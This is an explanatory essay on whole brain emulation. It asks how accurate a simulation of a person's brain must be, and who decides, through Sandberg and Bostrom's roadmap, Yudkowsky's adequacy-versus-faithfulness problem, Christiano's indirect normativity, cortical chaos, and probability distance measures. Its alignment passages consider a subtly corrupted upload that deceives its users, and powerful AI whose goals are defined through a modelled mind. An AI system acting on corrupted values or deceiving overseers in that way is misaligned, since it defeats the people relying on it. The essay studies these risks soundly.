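# Adequate and faithful simulation of an uploaded human brain: how good is good enough, and who decides

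## What is an uploaded brain, and why ask how good is good enough?

An uploaded brain, or upload, is a computer program that runs as a copy of one particular person's brain, made from a detailed scan. That person is called the original. "Mind uploading" is the popular name for this and "whole brain emulation" is the technical one. As of December 2026, no emulation of a human brain exists, so any account of how a human upload would behave relies on argument and on extrapolation from smaller nervous systems.

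In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom mention several reasons for wanting uploads: a test bed for neuroscience, backup copies of people, and the large economic effects that copyable brains could have. But no copy will be exact, because scans miss things, software simplifies, and the brain is probably chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer match. Somebody therefore has to decide which differences are acceptable. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a collection of views from MIT researchers, the doctoral student Jeffrey Brown II notes that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means. Some of his colleagues think that data on brain activity would suffice, while others insist on accurate biophysics.

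### The parts of the brain

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron gathers electrical signals along its branches, and when enough of them arrive close together it fires, sending a brief pulse (a spike) down a long fibre called the axon. Where the axon meets another neuron there is usually a synapse, a junction where the first cell releases a chemical that makes the second more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. Most neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of how a brain learns and remembers.

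The adult human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of progress since the Oxford roadmap. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, the smaller structure at the back of the head. Estimates of the number of synapses differ by a factor of ten, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

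Neuromodulators, such as serotonin and dopamine, are chemicals that act more slowly and more widely than the signal at a single synapse. They change how readily whole populations of neurons respond and how easily their synapses strengthen or weaken. Mood, sleep, appetite and self-control depend partly on them, and many psychiatric drugs work by altering their levels or effects. A mistake in simulating a neuromodulator can therefore affect many more connections than a mistake in simulating one synapse.

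### From a brain to a program

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a route with three stages, which they call scanning, translation and simulation. In scanning, technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into pieces and image them under a microscope. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so the workshop's participants thought the images would have to resolve 5 nanometres in two directions and 50 in the third. In translation, software corrects distortions, fills in missing data, traces each cell through the slices, finds the synapses, and estimates how strong each connection is and how each type of cell behaves. In simulation, a computer applies equations for neurons and synapses to the resulting database of parts, moment by moment, while a simulated body in simulated surroundings supplies sensory input and carries out movements.

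Zanichelli and colleagues would also record the brain's activity before the scan, while its owner is alive. Anatomy shows which neurons connect, but not how fast they fire or how strongly they drive one another. Activity recordings help to supply those numbers, and can later be used to check the model. The scan takes place after death and destroys the brain, so the finished copy cannot be compared with a living original. Sandberg and Bostrom also consider gentler methods, such as scanning by microscopic devices inside the living brain, but nobody has developed them.

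Sandberg and Bostrom assume that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. They would need a complete list of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes state, and the rest would follow when the program ran. This assumption makes the project conceivable, since nobody knows how a brain produces a personality. But the builders might finish an upload without knowing which of its billions of details make the person kind, patient or honest, so they could not check those details first.

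For human brains, every stage is far from complete. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, roughly 0.00007% of the whole. It came from the temporal cortex of a patient having epilepsy surgery. The images filled 1.4 petabytes, and the original release included only 104 fully checked cells out of roughly 16,000. Images of an entire human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would need more than a million times as much storage. Recording from a living human brain is no easier, since a single modern probe, inserted during surgery, picks up around 100 neurons at a time. The University of Warwick's *WMG academic leads review on digital twin brains* (September 2026) summarised a new review of the field, which judges a full map of a human brain's synapses to be far from technically or economically feasible. Its lead author,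 Ruohan Zhang, argues that a copy of an individual is limited by how much of that person's living brain can be measured, and that the number of neurons a computer can handle is the wrong thing to count.

Some programs have as many units as a human brain but are not uploads. The "Digital Twin Brain" of Lu and colleagues, one of several such projects that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, has 86 billion model neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Its makers had no map of actual synapses. They estimated the wiring from brain imaging in blocks three millimetres wide, each of which holds a vast number of cells. The model reproduces some patterns in brain scans, and it predicted with moderate success how people rated emotional pictures, but it is not a copy of any particular person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues class such work as feasibility studies, done mainly to find out whether a computer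 can run a simulation of this size.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the internal causes at some stated level of detail. Most later writers have kept this distinction. An emulation is therefore one kind of simulation, and "simulation" can serve as the general word for both.

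They also give a stricter version. Suppose that a system has a state *x*, which changes at each step by a rule *f* that takes account of the inputs *I*, and that a function *g* turns the state into an output *O*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. It simulates the first system if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first system if, in addition, *F* is the same as the first system's rule *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes a model that works quite differently and gives the right outputs only because of how *G* is built.

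Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

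Taken strictly, though, the definition fails for brains. In a chaotic system, even a tiny initial error makes the copy and the original drift apart, and a circuit of just three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard. Real brains are noisy, yet people remain recognisably themselves. If a model's errors are smaller than this noise, the copy does something the original might have done. The proposal is sensible, but it changes the aim from matching what the original would do to staying within the range of what it could have done, and someone has to decide how wide that range is.

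It is also unsettled how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from broad functional modules (level 1) down to quantum interactions between molecules (level 11). An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, which range from networks of spiking neurons down to the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of a cell. Two participants hoped that something coarser would do, and two suspected that early emulations would need to track proteins. The choice matters for character because the list includes the state of the neuromodulators only from level 5. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues write that it is still unresolved which biological details an emulation needs, and they report that most models leave out neuromodulation.

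### Degrees of success

Sandberg and Bostrom judge the success of a brain emulation by a series of criteria, ordered from lower to higher levels. The lower levels are a parts list, a complete scan, a database that combines the two, and a program that shows basic brain activity such as sleeping and waking states. Only the higher levels concern a person.

| Level | Kind of emulation | What it has to achieve |
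|---|---|---|
| 4 | Species-generic | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of human beings, though of nobody in particular |
| 5 | Individual | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, and closer to it than any other brain is, with most of that brain's memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit | Acceptance in a social role, such as a job; at the limit, people who know the original cannot tell whose answers they are getting |
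| 6b | Mind | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity | Continuation of the original person, who would have reason to care about the upload's future as their own |

Sandberg and Bostrom leave the last three criteria on their ladder unexamined. They describe them as poorly understood and hard to turn into tests, and say it is not obvious how the three relate to one another or how far success at levels 4 and 5 would bring them about. Leaving them out was reasonable for an engineering roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues also set aside consciousness and the preservation of personality. Two of the main technical surveys of the subject therefore cover very little about whether a copied brain would be fit to stand in for someone, though they discuss how to make the copy at length.

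Level 5 does not fill the gap. As worded, it only requires the upload to be closer to the original than other people's brains are, and those differ from the original a great deal. An upload that kept the original's memories, skills and turns of phrase but lacked the original's conscience could meet this criterion and might still be dangerous.

### The problem as Yudkowsky posed it

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) starts from this kind of failure in *Faithful simulation*, a short article on Arbital, a website that explained problems in AI alignment. He assumes that the upload is built by an AI much more capable than any human engineer. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes this type of AI as a "genie", an artificial general intelligence that carries out human orders of limited scope, each of which it can finish with a bounded amount of effort. A "sovereign", by contrast,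 pursues long-term goals on its own. The advantage of a genie is that its users may not have to explain all of human values to it, only one task well enough that it does no harm while carrying it out. *Task-directed AGI* calls even this difficult.

The task here is to scan a human being and run the result. Yudkowsky has in mind a "pivotal act", his term for a single deed with a decisive effect on the future. Uploads of trustworthy people, running faster than living brains, might produce valuable and reliable work long before the people themselves could. The uploads need to be fast, since one that thought no faster than its original would add little, and this encourages builders to leave out detail. The Digital Twin Brain, with very simple model neurons and about 14,000 graphics processors, ran at least 65 times slower than real time. Yudkowsky allows for far better machines, but he still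 expects the simulation to work at some level well above individual quarks, and every simplification can introduce an error.

In his example of such an error, the AI's model of serotonin is very slightly off, in the same direction throughout the brain, and the upload might turn out to be a psychopath as a result. Yudkowsky does not estimate how large the skew would have to be, and his illustration is not based on any experiment. It is useful because the upload could have this error without visibly malfunctioning. It would talk, remember and reason, and its users would have started it because they meant to trust what it told them. An AI instructed only to make the simulation "accurate" would have no reason to treat this error as worse than a harmless one of the same size.

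A perfect copy isn't feasible, so the order has to specify which imperfections are allowed. Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways to do this. An adequate simulation produces almost the same expected value in a given use as the original would. A faithful simulation stays within a stated distance of the original's workings, by a measure that is meant not to depend on what anyone values. Users want adequacy, but an AI can judge it only if it knows what they care about, and the task was limited to avoid having to teach it that. Faithfulness might be simpler to specify, but it would have to be strict enough to forbid the skew in serotonin, and Yudkowsky accepts that it might then also forbid many changes that no one would mind.

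## What makes a simulation adequate?

Yudkowsky defines adequacy for any physical process, including a human brain. He supposes that some process would produce trustworthy and very valuable information if it ran for long enough in a given environment. An example might be a careful scientist who works on one problem for thirty years. People who want the answer sooner could run a faster simulation of the scientist, as long as it was adequate.

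### The criterion as a formula

Let *D* be the original process, *S* the simulation and *V* a measure of value. In symbols, *S* is adequate for a given use if

|E[*V* | using *S*] − E[*V* | using *D*]| ≤ ε

*D* is the person together with the surroundings: the problem, the books and colleagues within reach, and the time allowed. *S* is the program that runs in the person's place. *V* assigns every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, and must account for all the consequences of using the program. If an upload gives a brilliant answer but also deceives its users, that outcome might score lower than no answer.

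E stands for expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The formula compares averages because even the real scientist, whose brain is chaotic, would not reach exactly the same result twice. The probabilities also have to reflect users' uncertainty about which faults a simulation has.

The last term, ε (epsilon), is the largest difference that the users will accept. Read literally, "within ε" also excludes a simulation that does much better than the original. For most purposes only a shortfall matters, though users might wonder whether a much better simulation was still a model of the same person.

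*V* and ε depend on the simulation's users and are not facts about the brain. *V* depends on what the users want from the simulation, which can include moral and practical aims as well as correct answers. Lusk and Elliott (2022) argue in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment* that scientists who want their assessments to reflect such values may need to build these aims into the goals against which they assess their work. The size of ε depends on what else the users could do. If they could easily wait a year for a better scan, they should tolerate very little loss. If their only alternative is no advice, they might sensibly accept a large loss.

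*What is an Adequate Model?* (Weil, 1983) describes two ways to judge a model. In the older one, from classical statistics, modellers correlate simulated values with historical ones and call the model invalid if the correlation falls below a threshold, regardless of the model's purpose. Weil called such standards "absolute". The other comes from decision theory, where the central concept is the value of information.

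### A worked example

Suppose an upload will advise a government on an irreversible decision. The original's advice would have been worth 1,000 units, and the largest tolerable expected loss, ε, is 1 unit. These figures are invented. The upload is certain to recall facts more slowly than the original did, which makes its advice worth 1 unit less. The expected loss is therefore 1 unit, so the fault is just tolerable.

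Suppose instead that recall is perfect but there is a 1% chance that the scan has corrupted the person's values. Corrupted advice would be worth 5,000 units less than the original's, or −4,000. The expected value of using the upload is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × (−4,000) = 950. The expected loss is 50, fifty times the limit, even though the upload is 99% likely to be flawless. To reduce the loss to 1, its makers would have to lower the chance of corruption to one in 5,000.

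The verdicts reverse if the same upload competes in a timed general-knowledge quiz, where slow recall would ruin its score and bad character can do little harm.

| Fault | Chance | Cost in advising | Expected loss in advising | Cost in the quiz | Expected loss in the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower recall | 100% | 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Corrupted values | 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 20 | 0.2 |

We can't judge whether an upload is adequate until someone specifies its use. With ε still at 1, slow recall is acceptable in the adviser but not in the contestant, while the risk to the upload's values is acceptable in the contestant but not in the adviser.

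The formula also treats a guaranteed loss of 50 units as equal to a 1% chance of losing 5,000. People who think the small chance of disaster is worse have to assign the disaster a larger loss in *V*, which is another judgement that measuring the brain can't settle.

### Why "preserve the brain's function" is also a value judgement

Yudkowsky argues that engineers can't avoid choosing *V* by ordering the AI to preserve whatever the brain computes and ignore the rest, because that order also contains a value judgement about which computations matter. A brain can be seen as computing many things, including whether its total number of synapse activations is odd or even. One extra activation changes the answer. An upload with billions of small deviations would get the answer wrong about half the time, and nobody would mind.

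No copy will be perfect, so some relations between the brain's inputs and outputs will change. Physics doesn't determine which of these changes matter. People have to decide, for example, that it matters whether the upload keeps a promise but not whether it picks an odd number when asked for any number.

Nothing in the brain responds to parity, so a biologist could exclude it by counting as functions only those effects that the rest of the body uses, or that natural selection favoured. But that still leaves many functions that users would not value equally. Natural selection probably favoured a craving for sugar and a fear of spiders more than scrupulous honesty about research results. If the AI can't model everything with the same accuracy, it still has to identify honesty as the priority. A measure of faithfulness, which needs no *V*, would have to protect honesty without singling it out.

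### How philosophers of science judge models

Scientists faced the same problem with much simpler models. Weisberg (2004), in *Who is a Modeler?*, tells how the mathematician Vito Volterra explained a puzzle about fish in the Adriatic. Fishing had dropped off during the First World War, yet sharks and other predators had become more common while several of the species they ate had become scarcer. Volterra imagined one population of predators and one of prey, and gave them only a few properties. In his model, the ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is

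ρ = *rb*/*m*

where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* is the death rate of the predators, and *b* is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. Fishing lowers *r* and raises *m*, so it lowers ρ. When the war reduced fishing, ρ rose, and the sharks did well.

Volterra's predator-prey model contains no geography, no climate and no other species. He could use it to explain which way the balance between predators and prey had shifted, but it would have been useless to a fishery that needed to know how many sharks to expect next spring. Weisberg concludes that a model's relation to the world depends partly on its user's intentions. The user decides which parts of the model stand for which parts of the world, which aspects of the world the model should cover, and how good the match has to be.

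Weisberg calls the standards for the match "fidelity criteria" and describes two kinds. A dynamical criterion concerns only the model's output. It might require, for instance, that the modelled numbers of predators and prey be within 10 of the true ones. A representational criterion concerns the causes inside the model, and tests whether it makes the right predictions for the right reasons. This is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between a simulation and an emulation. Despite the name, Weisberg's criteria belong with adequacy and not with Yudkowsky's faithfulness, because modellers choose them to suit their aims. In one of his examples, a biologist advising on rat control during an epidemic needs very accurate forecasts of how each poison will affect the number of rats, while an exact account of how cats and rats interact matters less.

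An upload taking a quiz might need to meet only a dynamical criterion. But if an upload must decide something unlike anything in the original's life, there are no past outputs to compare, so its users would have to rely on the simulation reproducing the right causes.

*Model Evaluation* (Parker 2020) gives two definitions of adequacy for a purpose. A model is adequate in a particular instance if using it then achieves the purpose, even by luck. It is adequate for a type of use if such uses are very likely to achieve the purpose. In both cases, success depends jointly on the model's target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. An accurate model can therefore fail because its equations are too complex for its users to learn anything from them. A model can also fail because one of its simplifications amplifies common errors in its input data, though it might succeed with better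 data.

Parker's main real case is a computer model that Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of this century. They needed sufficiently accurate results about floods and droughts, and a model fast enough to try out many policies within a five-year programme. They also praised their model for being easy to inspect and adapt. For uploads, how they are used might matter just as much. An upload could be adequate if its every recommendation went to a committee of sceptical experts, but inadequate if it acted alone.

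Parker's "very likely" test and Yudkowsky's expected-value test can give different results. The adviser with a 1% risk of corrupted values would succeed 99 times in 100, which most people would call very likely, but the expected loss is still far too large. Parker notes that the required probability can vary with how important it is to achieve the purpose. But a failure to help and a betrayal both count as not achieving it, and the betrayal may be thousands of times worse. The expected-value formula is therefore the better guide where failure could be catastrophic.

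A simulation can also be adequate despite large errors if they cancel out. Parker points out that a forecast may be good because every contributing error is small, or because big errors offset one another. If an upload's synapses released too little serotonin and its receptors were too sensitive to it, the upload might behave normally. An engineer who checked only the synapses would find a serious fault, but fixing it without adjusting the receptors would make the upload worse. So although evaluators can judge the accuracy of each part separately, they often can't judge adequacy that way.

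Climate scientists already sometimes judge a model by its adequacy for a particular purpose, rather than as good or bad overall. The conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some of the newest models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

The philosopher Joel Katzav doubts that such judgements are often possible. He proposes that climate scientists ask only whether a model's results are real possibilities, meaning roughly that nobody has good reason to rule them out. Parker replies that this is still a test of adequacy, but for the less demanding purpose of finding out what could happen. Her reply also applies to uploads. Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard requires only that a copy do something the original might have done. That may be enough for someone who wants to know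 what advice a dead friend could have given, but not for someone who will act on the advice without further thought, because a person might have done many things, some of them disastrous.

*A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) uses a case from the study of microbes to argue that adequacy for a purpose can be a poor standard when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. This could easily be true of brain scans. Technicians might preserve and scan a brain decades before anyone decided what the upload was for, and they would have to choose which chemicals to record without knowing *V* or ε.

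### A use in which small faults could matter greatly

In 2012 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a use for brain simulation, specifying a powerful AI's goal, in which almost any fault in the simulated person's values could do great harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined the term "indirect normativity" for specifying a goal through a procedure that would find it, without writing out its content. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned this idea into a precise definition. Christiano did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first exactly specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restriction.

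*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, outlines a proposal in which researchers collect detailed data about a real human and define a virtual human as the simplest system that would match those data. They suppose that this virtual human has vast computing power and can copy himself, and they define the AI's goal as whatever he would finally report that he values. The AI acts on its best estimate of that report and tries to improve the estimate as it learns more.

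In the formula, *D* is the real person reflecting under these conditions, *S* is the virtual human, and *V* covers everything the AI would ever do with the result. A small fault could have large effects because the copies would all share it, so they could not correct one another, and because long reflection would give it time to grow. If each simulated year carried a 0.1% chance of some lasting corruption, the chance over 500 years would be about 39%. Nobody could calculate the loss or tell whether the virtual human was adequate, because both would require already knowing *V*, which the procedure exists to find.

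The standard for choosing the model is another weakness. "The simplest system that matches the data" is a dynamical criterion in Weisberg's sense. It concerns recorded outputs, but the model's intended use depends on its outputs in a situation no human has ever been in.

*Human Minds are Fragile*, a 2015 forum post, makes the related objection that small physical changes to a brain can transform a person's moral intuitions. Finding the simplest description that still acts like the person may therefore be as hard as teaching an AI human values directly, which the proposal was meant to avoid. Several commenters noticed that some of the post's examples are overstated. One pointed out that scientists are poor at predicting how even well-known brain injuries will affect an individual.

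Christiano answered in the comments that fragility should make a person easier to specify. If a slightly wrong model makes bad predictions, observations of the person will soon rule it out. This is a good reply for faults that show up in ordinary behaviour, but much weaker for a fault that would appear only after a century of reflection, because the data would contain no evidence of it.

Another objection is that the proposal turns moral questions into technical settings. Somebody has to choose the person, the age at which to copy them, their simulated surroundings and how long they may think, and different choices might produce different goals. A person who has spent centuries with only copies of himself for company might reach conclusions that the original would find appalling. Even a perfect simulation would then give a bad result, but it would still count as adequate because the formula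 only compares *S* with *D* and does not measure whether *D* was a good idea.

Christiano moved towards proposals that rely less on a single long deliberation. *Superintelligence 21* quotes his later idea of an "approval-directed" AI, which estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. He expected this to be easier to define and more robust to errors. He also recommended, in his comments on *Human Minds are Fragile*, instructing an AI to, for example, ask people when the time comes, which he considered much less fragile than defining value through a modelled mind.

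He went further in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, an online discussion of work at the Alignment Research Center, which he founded. He wrote that the kind of solution the centre was working on was no substitute for people deciding for themselves how to reflect and what to value. He could imagine an AI that replaced the normal process of moral deliberation, but every such proposal he had seen struck him as really bad. If living people go on deliberating, they have a chance to notice and correct mistakes in a model of them, so those mistakes would do less harm.

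### Why nobody can check adequacy directly

To apply the formula, users need to know what value the original would have produced. Parker describes a direct test of adequacy as trying the model in a sample of its intended uses and counting the successes. A wind-farm operator can do this by forecasting tomorrow's output and comparing it with the actual output a day later. Some direct tests are possible but undesirable, such as letting a reactor leak to test a model of how radioactive material drifts. Others are impossible, such as testing all the climate projections made for different scenarios of future emissions, because at most one of those scenarios will happen.

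An upload of a dead person resembles the climate projections, because the original will never do the work and so can't provide an answer to compare with the upload's. If the original is alive, testers can compare the two on small tasks, but anyone who could get the original's answer to the large task in time would not need the upload.

Users might try to estimate only the difference between the two expected values, as the worked example did. In that example, the 1,000 units that the original's advice was worth did not affect the loss, which depended on the probability and severity of each fault in a list. Such a list omits faults that nobody has thought of, and small probabilities are hard to establish. To be 95% confident that a method of making uploads corrupts values in fewer than one case in 5,000, testers would have to examine about 15,000 uploads and find no corruption. They would also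 have to be able to recognise corruption whenever it occurred.

That leaves indirect tests, in which evaluators try the model on something similar and allow for the differences. Parker's example is a model of how radioactive material would spread around a reactor in hilly country. If scientists have tested it only over simple terrain, its success there is weak evidence of how it would perform in the hills. Likewise, an upload's sound advice about ordinary problems would be weak evidence of how it would handle great power or centuries of solitude. Parker's handbook chapter *Model Evaluation* (2024) lists further obstacles, including scarce observations of the target and models too opaque for anyone to see how they work.

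Haasnoot and colleagues could not test their Rhine model directly. They checked its parts against past records, compared it with more complex models, and asked whether experts found its responses plausible. They concluded from the favourable results that the model was adequate but, as Parker notes, did not explain why those results were enough.

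## Can a simulation be called faithful without deciding what matters about the person?

Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could judge faithfulness without knowing *V*, the measure of value. The AI would compare the simulated brain with the real one by some fixed measure of distance and accept the simulation if the distance was small.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe faithfulness as a quantitative measure of how well a model's predictions match a biological reference, and they keep it separate from whether the model counts as an emulation. They do not settle which predictions to compare, and they report that the field lacks standard criteria for evaluating emulations. A measure could be based on the exact sequence of brain states, the size of the errors relative to the brain's own noise, the probabilities of different outcomes, or the behaviour of small pieces of brain.

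### Following the same path

The strict definition that Sandberg and Bostrom give in a footnote also limits how far the simulation's state, *X*(*t*), may be from the original's, *x*(*t*):

*X*(0) = *x*(0) + ε₂ and |*x*(*t*) − *X*(*t*)| < ε₁

Here ε₂ is the error in the starting state, and ε₁ is the largest gap the definition allows afterwards. Both differ from the ε in the adequacy formula, which measured lost value, and the definition does not include *V*.

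In a chaotic system, though, a small gap between two states grows by a roughly constant factor in each unit of time, until they are no more alike than two of the system's states picked at random. Suppose the gap grew 2.7 times larger every 20 milliseconds (an invented figure). A starting error of one part in a trillion would reach full size in about 0.55 seconds. A scan a thousand times more precise would delay this by only about 0.14 seconds.

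Real cortex amplifies small differences. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from inside neurons in the barrel cortex of living rats, which handles touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, a single spike would lead to more than 20,000 others in three rounds, but the cortex damps such cascades. *Between perfectly critical and fully irregular* (2018) estimates, from a model checked against recordings, that one extra spike typically leads to 20 to 1,000 more in total before the disturbance dies away.

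Average activity recovers, but the exact pattern of spikes does not. In the model networks of *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011), very small disturbances often faded completely. But when a single neuron failed to fire, the network's detailed state soon bore no resemblance to what it would have been, even though one extra spike elsewhere made up for the missing one almost at once and the overall firing rate hardly changed.

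Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, did a similar experiment on a much more detailed model of a piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the model's complete state, then restarted from it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs had diverged by more than half as much as they ever would. The researchers then switched off the randomness and gave all the neurons a tiny pulse of current, which moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds. The runs took longer to diverge but ended up about as different. The review *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* reports that an early model of the whole cortex, by Izhikevich and Edelman, was also extremely sensitive to its starting state.

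A scan of dead tissue records the brain's structure but not its ongoing activity, so an upload could not start in the state the living brain was in. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the upload would not remember the period just before the scan. They don't think this would destroy the person, because people have still been themselves after waking from comas and after near-drownings in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity.

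So the path standard is far too strict, because even the original person would fail it. Synapses are unreliable. Nolte and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the cortex of a living animal, a spike arriving at a synapse between two large cells of a certain type triggers the release of neurotransmitter only about 10% of the time. If someone could rewind a person by one second and let that second happen again, the person's brain would depart from its first path almost immediately.

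The standard can also be too lenient. The brain's state includes voltages, chemical concentrations and synapse strengths, and to combine them into one distance, somebody has to decide how many millivolts count as much as a given change in serotonin. If serotonin gets little weight, a large error in it will hardly affect the total. A formula without *V* can therefore still contain a judgement about what matters, in its choice of units.

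### Errors smaller than the brain's own noise

Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. London and colleagues calculated that the amplification they had measured must make voltages inside neurons vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus. Nolte and colleagues found that adding noise to their model sped up the divergence only if the noise moved voltages by more than about 1 millivolt, because unreliable synapses were already causing so much variation.

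Rounding errors in the computer are much smaller than this noise. By Sandberg and Bostrom's formula, a variable stored with 16 bits has a signal about 65,000 times larger than its rounding error. It would be far harder to keep errors in the scan and in the equations for neurons and synapses below the noise.

It is also hard to tell how much of the brain's variability is noise. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers, and tracked the whiskers closely. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is theoretically possible when neurons can only fire whole spikes. An experimenter who had not tracked the whiskers might have mistaken much of this activity for noise,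 and an engineer who relied on that estimate of the noise would tolerate errors large enough to destroy real information.

The noise also varies. When Nolte and colleagues fed their model realistic signals from the thalamus, which relays sensory information to the cortex, a small group of neurons fired at almost exactly the same times in every run, although the network as a whole was still chaotic. *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* calls this combination of irregular single neurons and consistent responses the "variability paradox". A single tolerance for the whole brain would be too loose for some neurons at some moments and needlessly strict for others.

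In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) asks what it would mean to copy a casino's slot machine. One copy might give the same results as the original on every spin, while another might be just as unpredictable but give its own results. The first copy would let its owner predict the original, which would then lose the unpredictability that makes it a slot machine. Shores suspects that the second copy is more faithful, and he is probably right about brains too, since few people would want an upload to repeat the original's random slips.

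He also argues that the brain's randomness may be "wild", the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's term for fluctuations that have no typical size. A perfect copy might then drift so far from the original that it became another person. If he is right, the noise standard fails, because it requires errors to be smaller than a typical fluctuation, and there would be no typical fluctuation. But his evidence is weak, because he relies on findings that brain activity contains "1/f" noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Those findings describe how the noise is spread over frequencies and don't show that enormous jumps occur. And if the noise were wild, the original would be just as likely to drift.

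The noise standard's main fault is that it does not require the right probabilities. Suppose the original tells a serious lie in one conversation out of a thousand. She might have lied in any particular conversation, so an upload that lies in every conversation never does anything she could not have done. The standard also limits only the size of errors, so a tiny skew in the same direction at every synapse would pass. A larger error in a voltage would fail, even if the voltage was too low to make the neuron fire with or without the error.

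### The same outcomes with the same probabilities

A better standard would compare how likely each outcome is. Let *P* be the probability distribution of outcomes when the original does the work, and *Q* the distribution when the simulation does it. The total variation distance *d* between them is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any event:

*d* = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

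where *A* can be any event at all, such as "she lies to the committee" or "the answer contains an even number of words". If *d* is 0, the distributions are identical, and if it is 1, the two never produce the same outcome. Chaos does not spoil this measure. Two runs of the same person would soon diverge, but they have the same distribution, so *d* is 0. The upload that lies in every conversation has a *d* of at least 0.999.

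This measure also gives a guarantee about value. Suppose that *V* is always between 0 and *B*. The average of such a quantity equals the area under the curve that shows, for each level *t*, the probability that *V* exceeds *t*. So the expected loss from using the simulation is

E[*V* | original] − E[*V* | simulation] = ∫₀ᴮ [*P*(*V* > *t*) − *Q*(*V* > *t*)] d*t* ≤ *B* × *d*

The inequality holds because "*V* exceeds *t*" is an event, so the difference in the square brackets is at most *d*. The proof works for every *V* in the range, including any that nobody has written down. An AI could therefore guarantee that a simulation was adequate without knowing what its users valued.

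For the government adviser in the earlier example, the worst outcome was worth −4,000 units and the best 1,000, so *B* is 5,000. The users would accept a loss of 1 unit, so *d* must be at most 1/5,000, or 0.0002. The worked example had the same limit on the chance of corrupted values, but here the AI reaches it without being told that honesty matters more than quick recall.

The users still have to supply *B* and the acceptable loss, so they must say how much is at stake, though not which outcomes are good. The standard will allow too large a chance of disaster if they underestimate the stakes, and it guarantees nothing if the stakes have no upper limit.

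This standard also forbids many harmless differences. An upload that always recalled facts slightly more slowly than the original would have a *d* close to 1 if the outcomes included the timing of its answers, but the adviser's slow recall caused a loss of only 1 unit. Under total variation, a sentence spoken a millisecond late is no closer to the original than a lie is. Engineers could leave exact times out of the outcome descriptions, or use a measure that counts some outcomes as nearly the same, but they would then be deciding which differences to ignore. They can't tighten the guarantee in any other way, because for any *P* and *Q* the loss can be exactly *B* × *d*. This happens when *V* equals *B* if the event whose probability differs most between *P* and *Q* occurs, and 0 otherwise.

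The distance *d* also limits how well a judge could tell the original from the simulation. A judge who saw a single outcome, and knew that the original and the simulation were equally likely to have produced it, could guess the source correctly with probability at most (1 + *d*)/2. Christiano proposed using such a judge as the standard in a comment on Yudkowsky's article.

### How small errors accumulate over time

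Nobody can observe the distribution *P* for a human life, because each life happens only once. Engineers would have to limit the error in each small step of the simulation and calculate how large the total error could be. They could use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over outcomes drawn from *P*, of the natural logarithm of *P*'s probability divided by *Q*'s, measured in nats. Its advantage is that it adds up over time. If each step contributes at most δ nats, whatever has happened before, *n* steps contribute at most *n*δ.

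Pinsker's inequality turns the total, *K*, into a limit on the distance:

*d* ≤ √(*K*/2)

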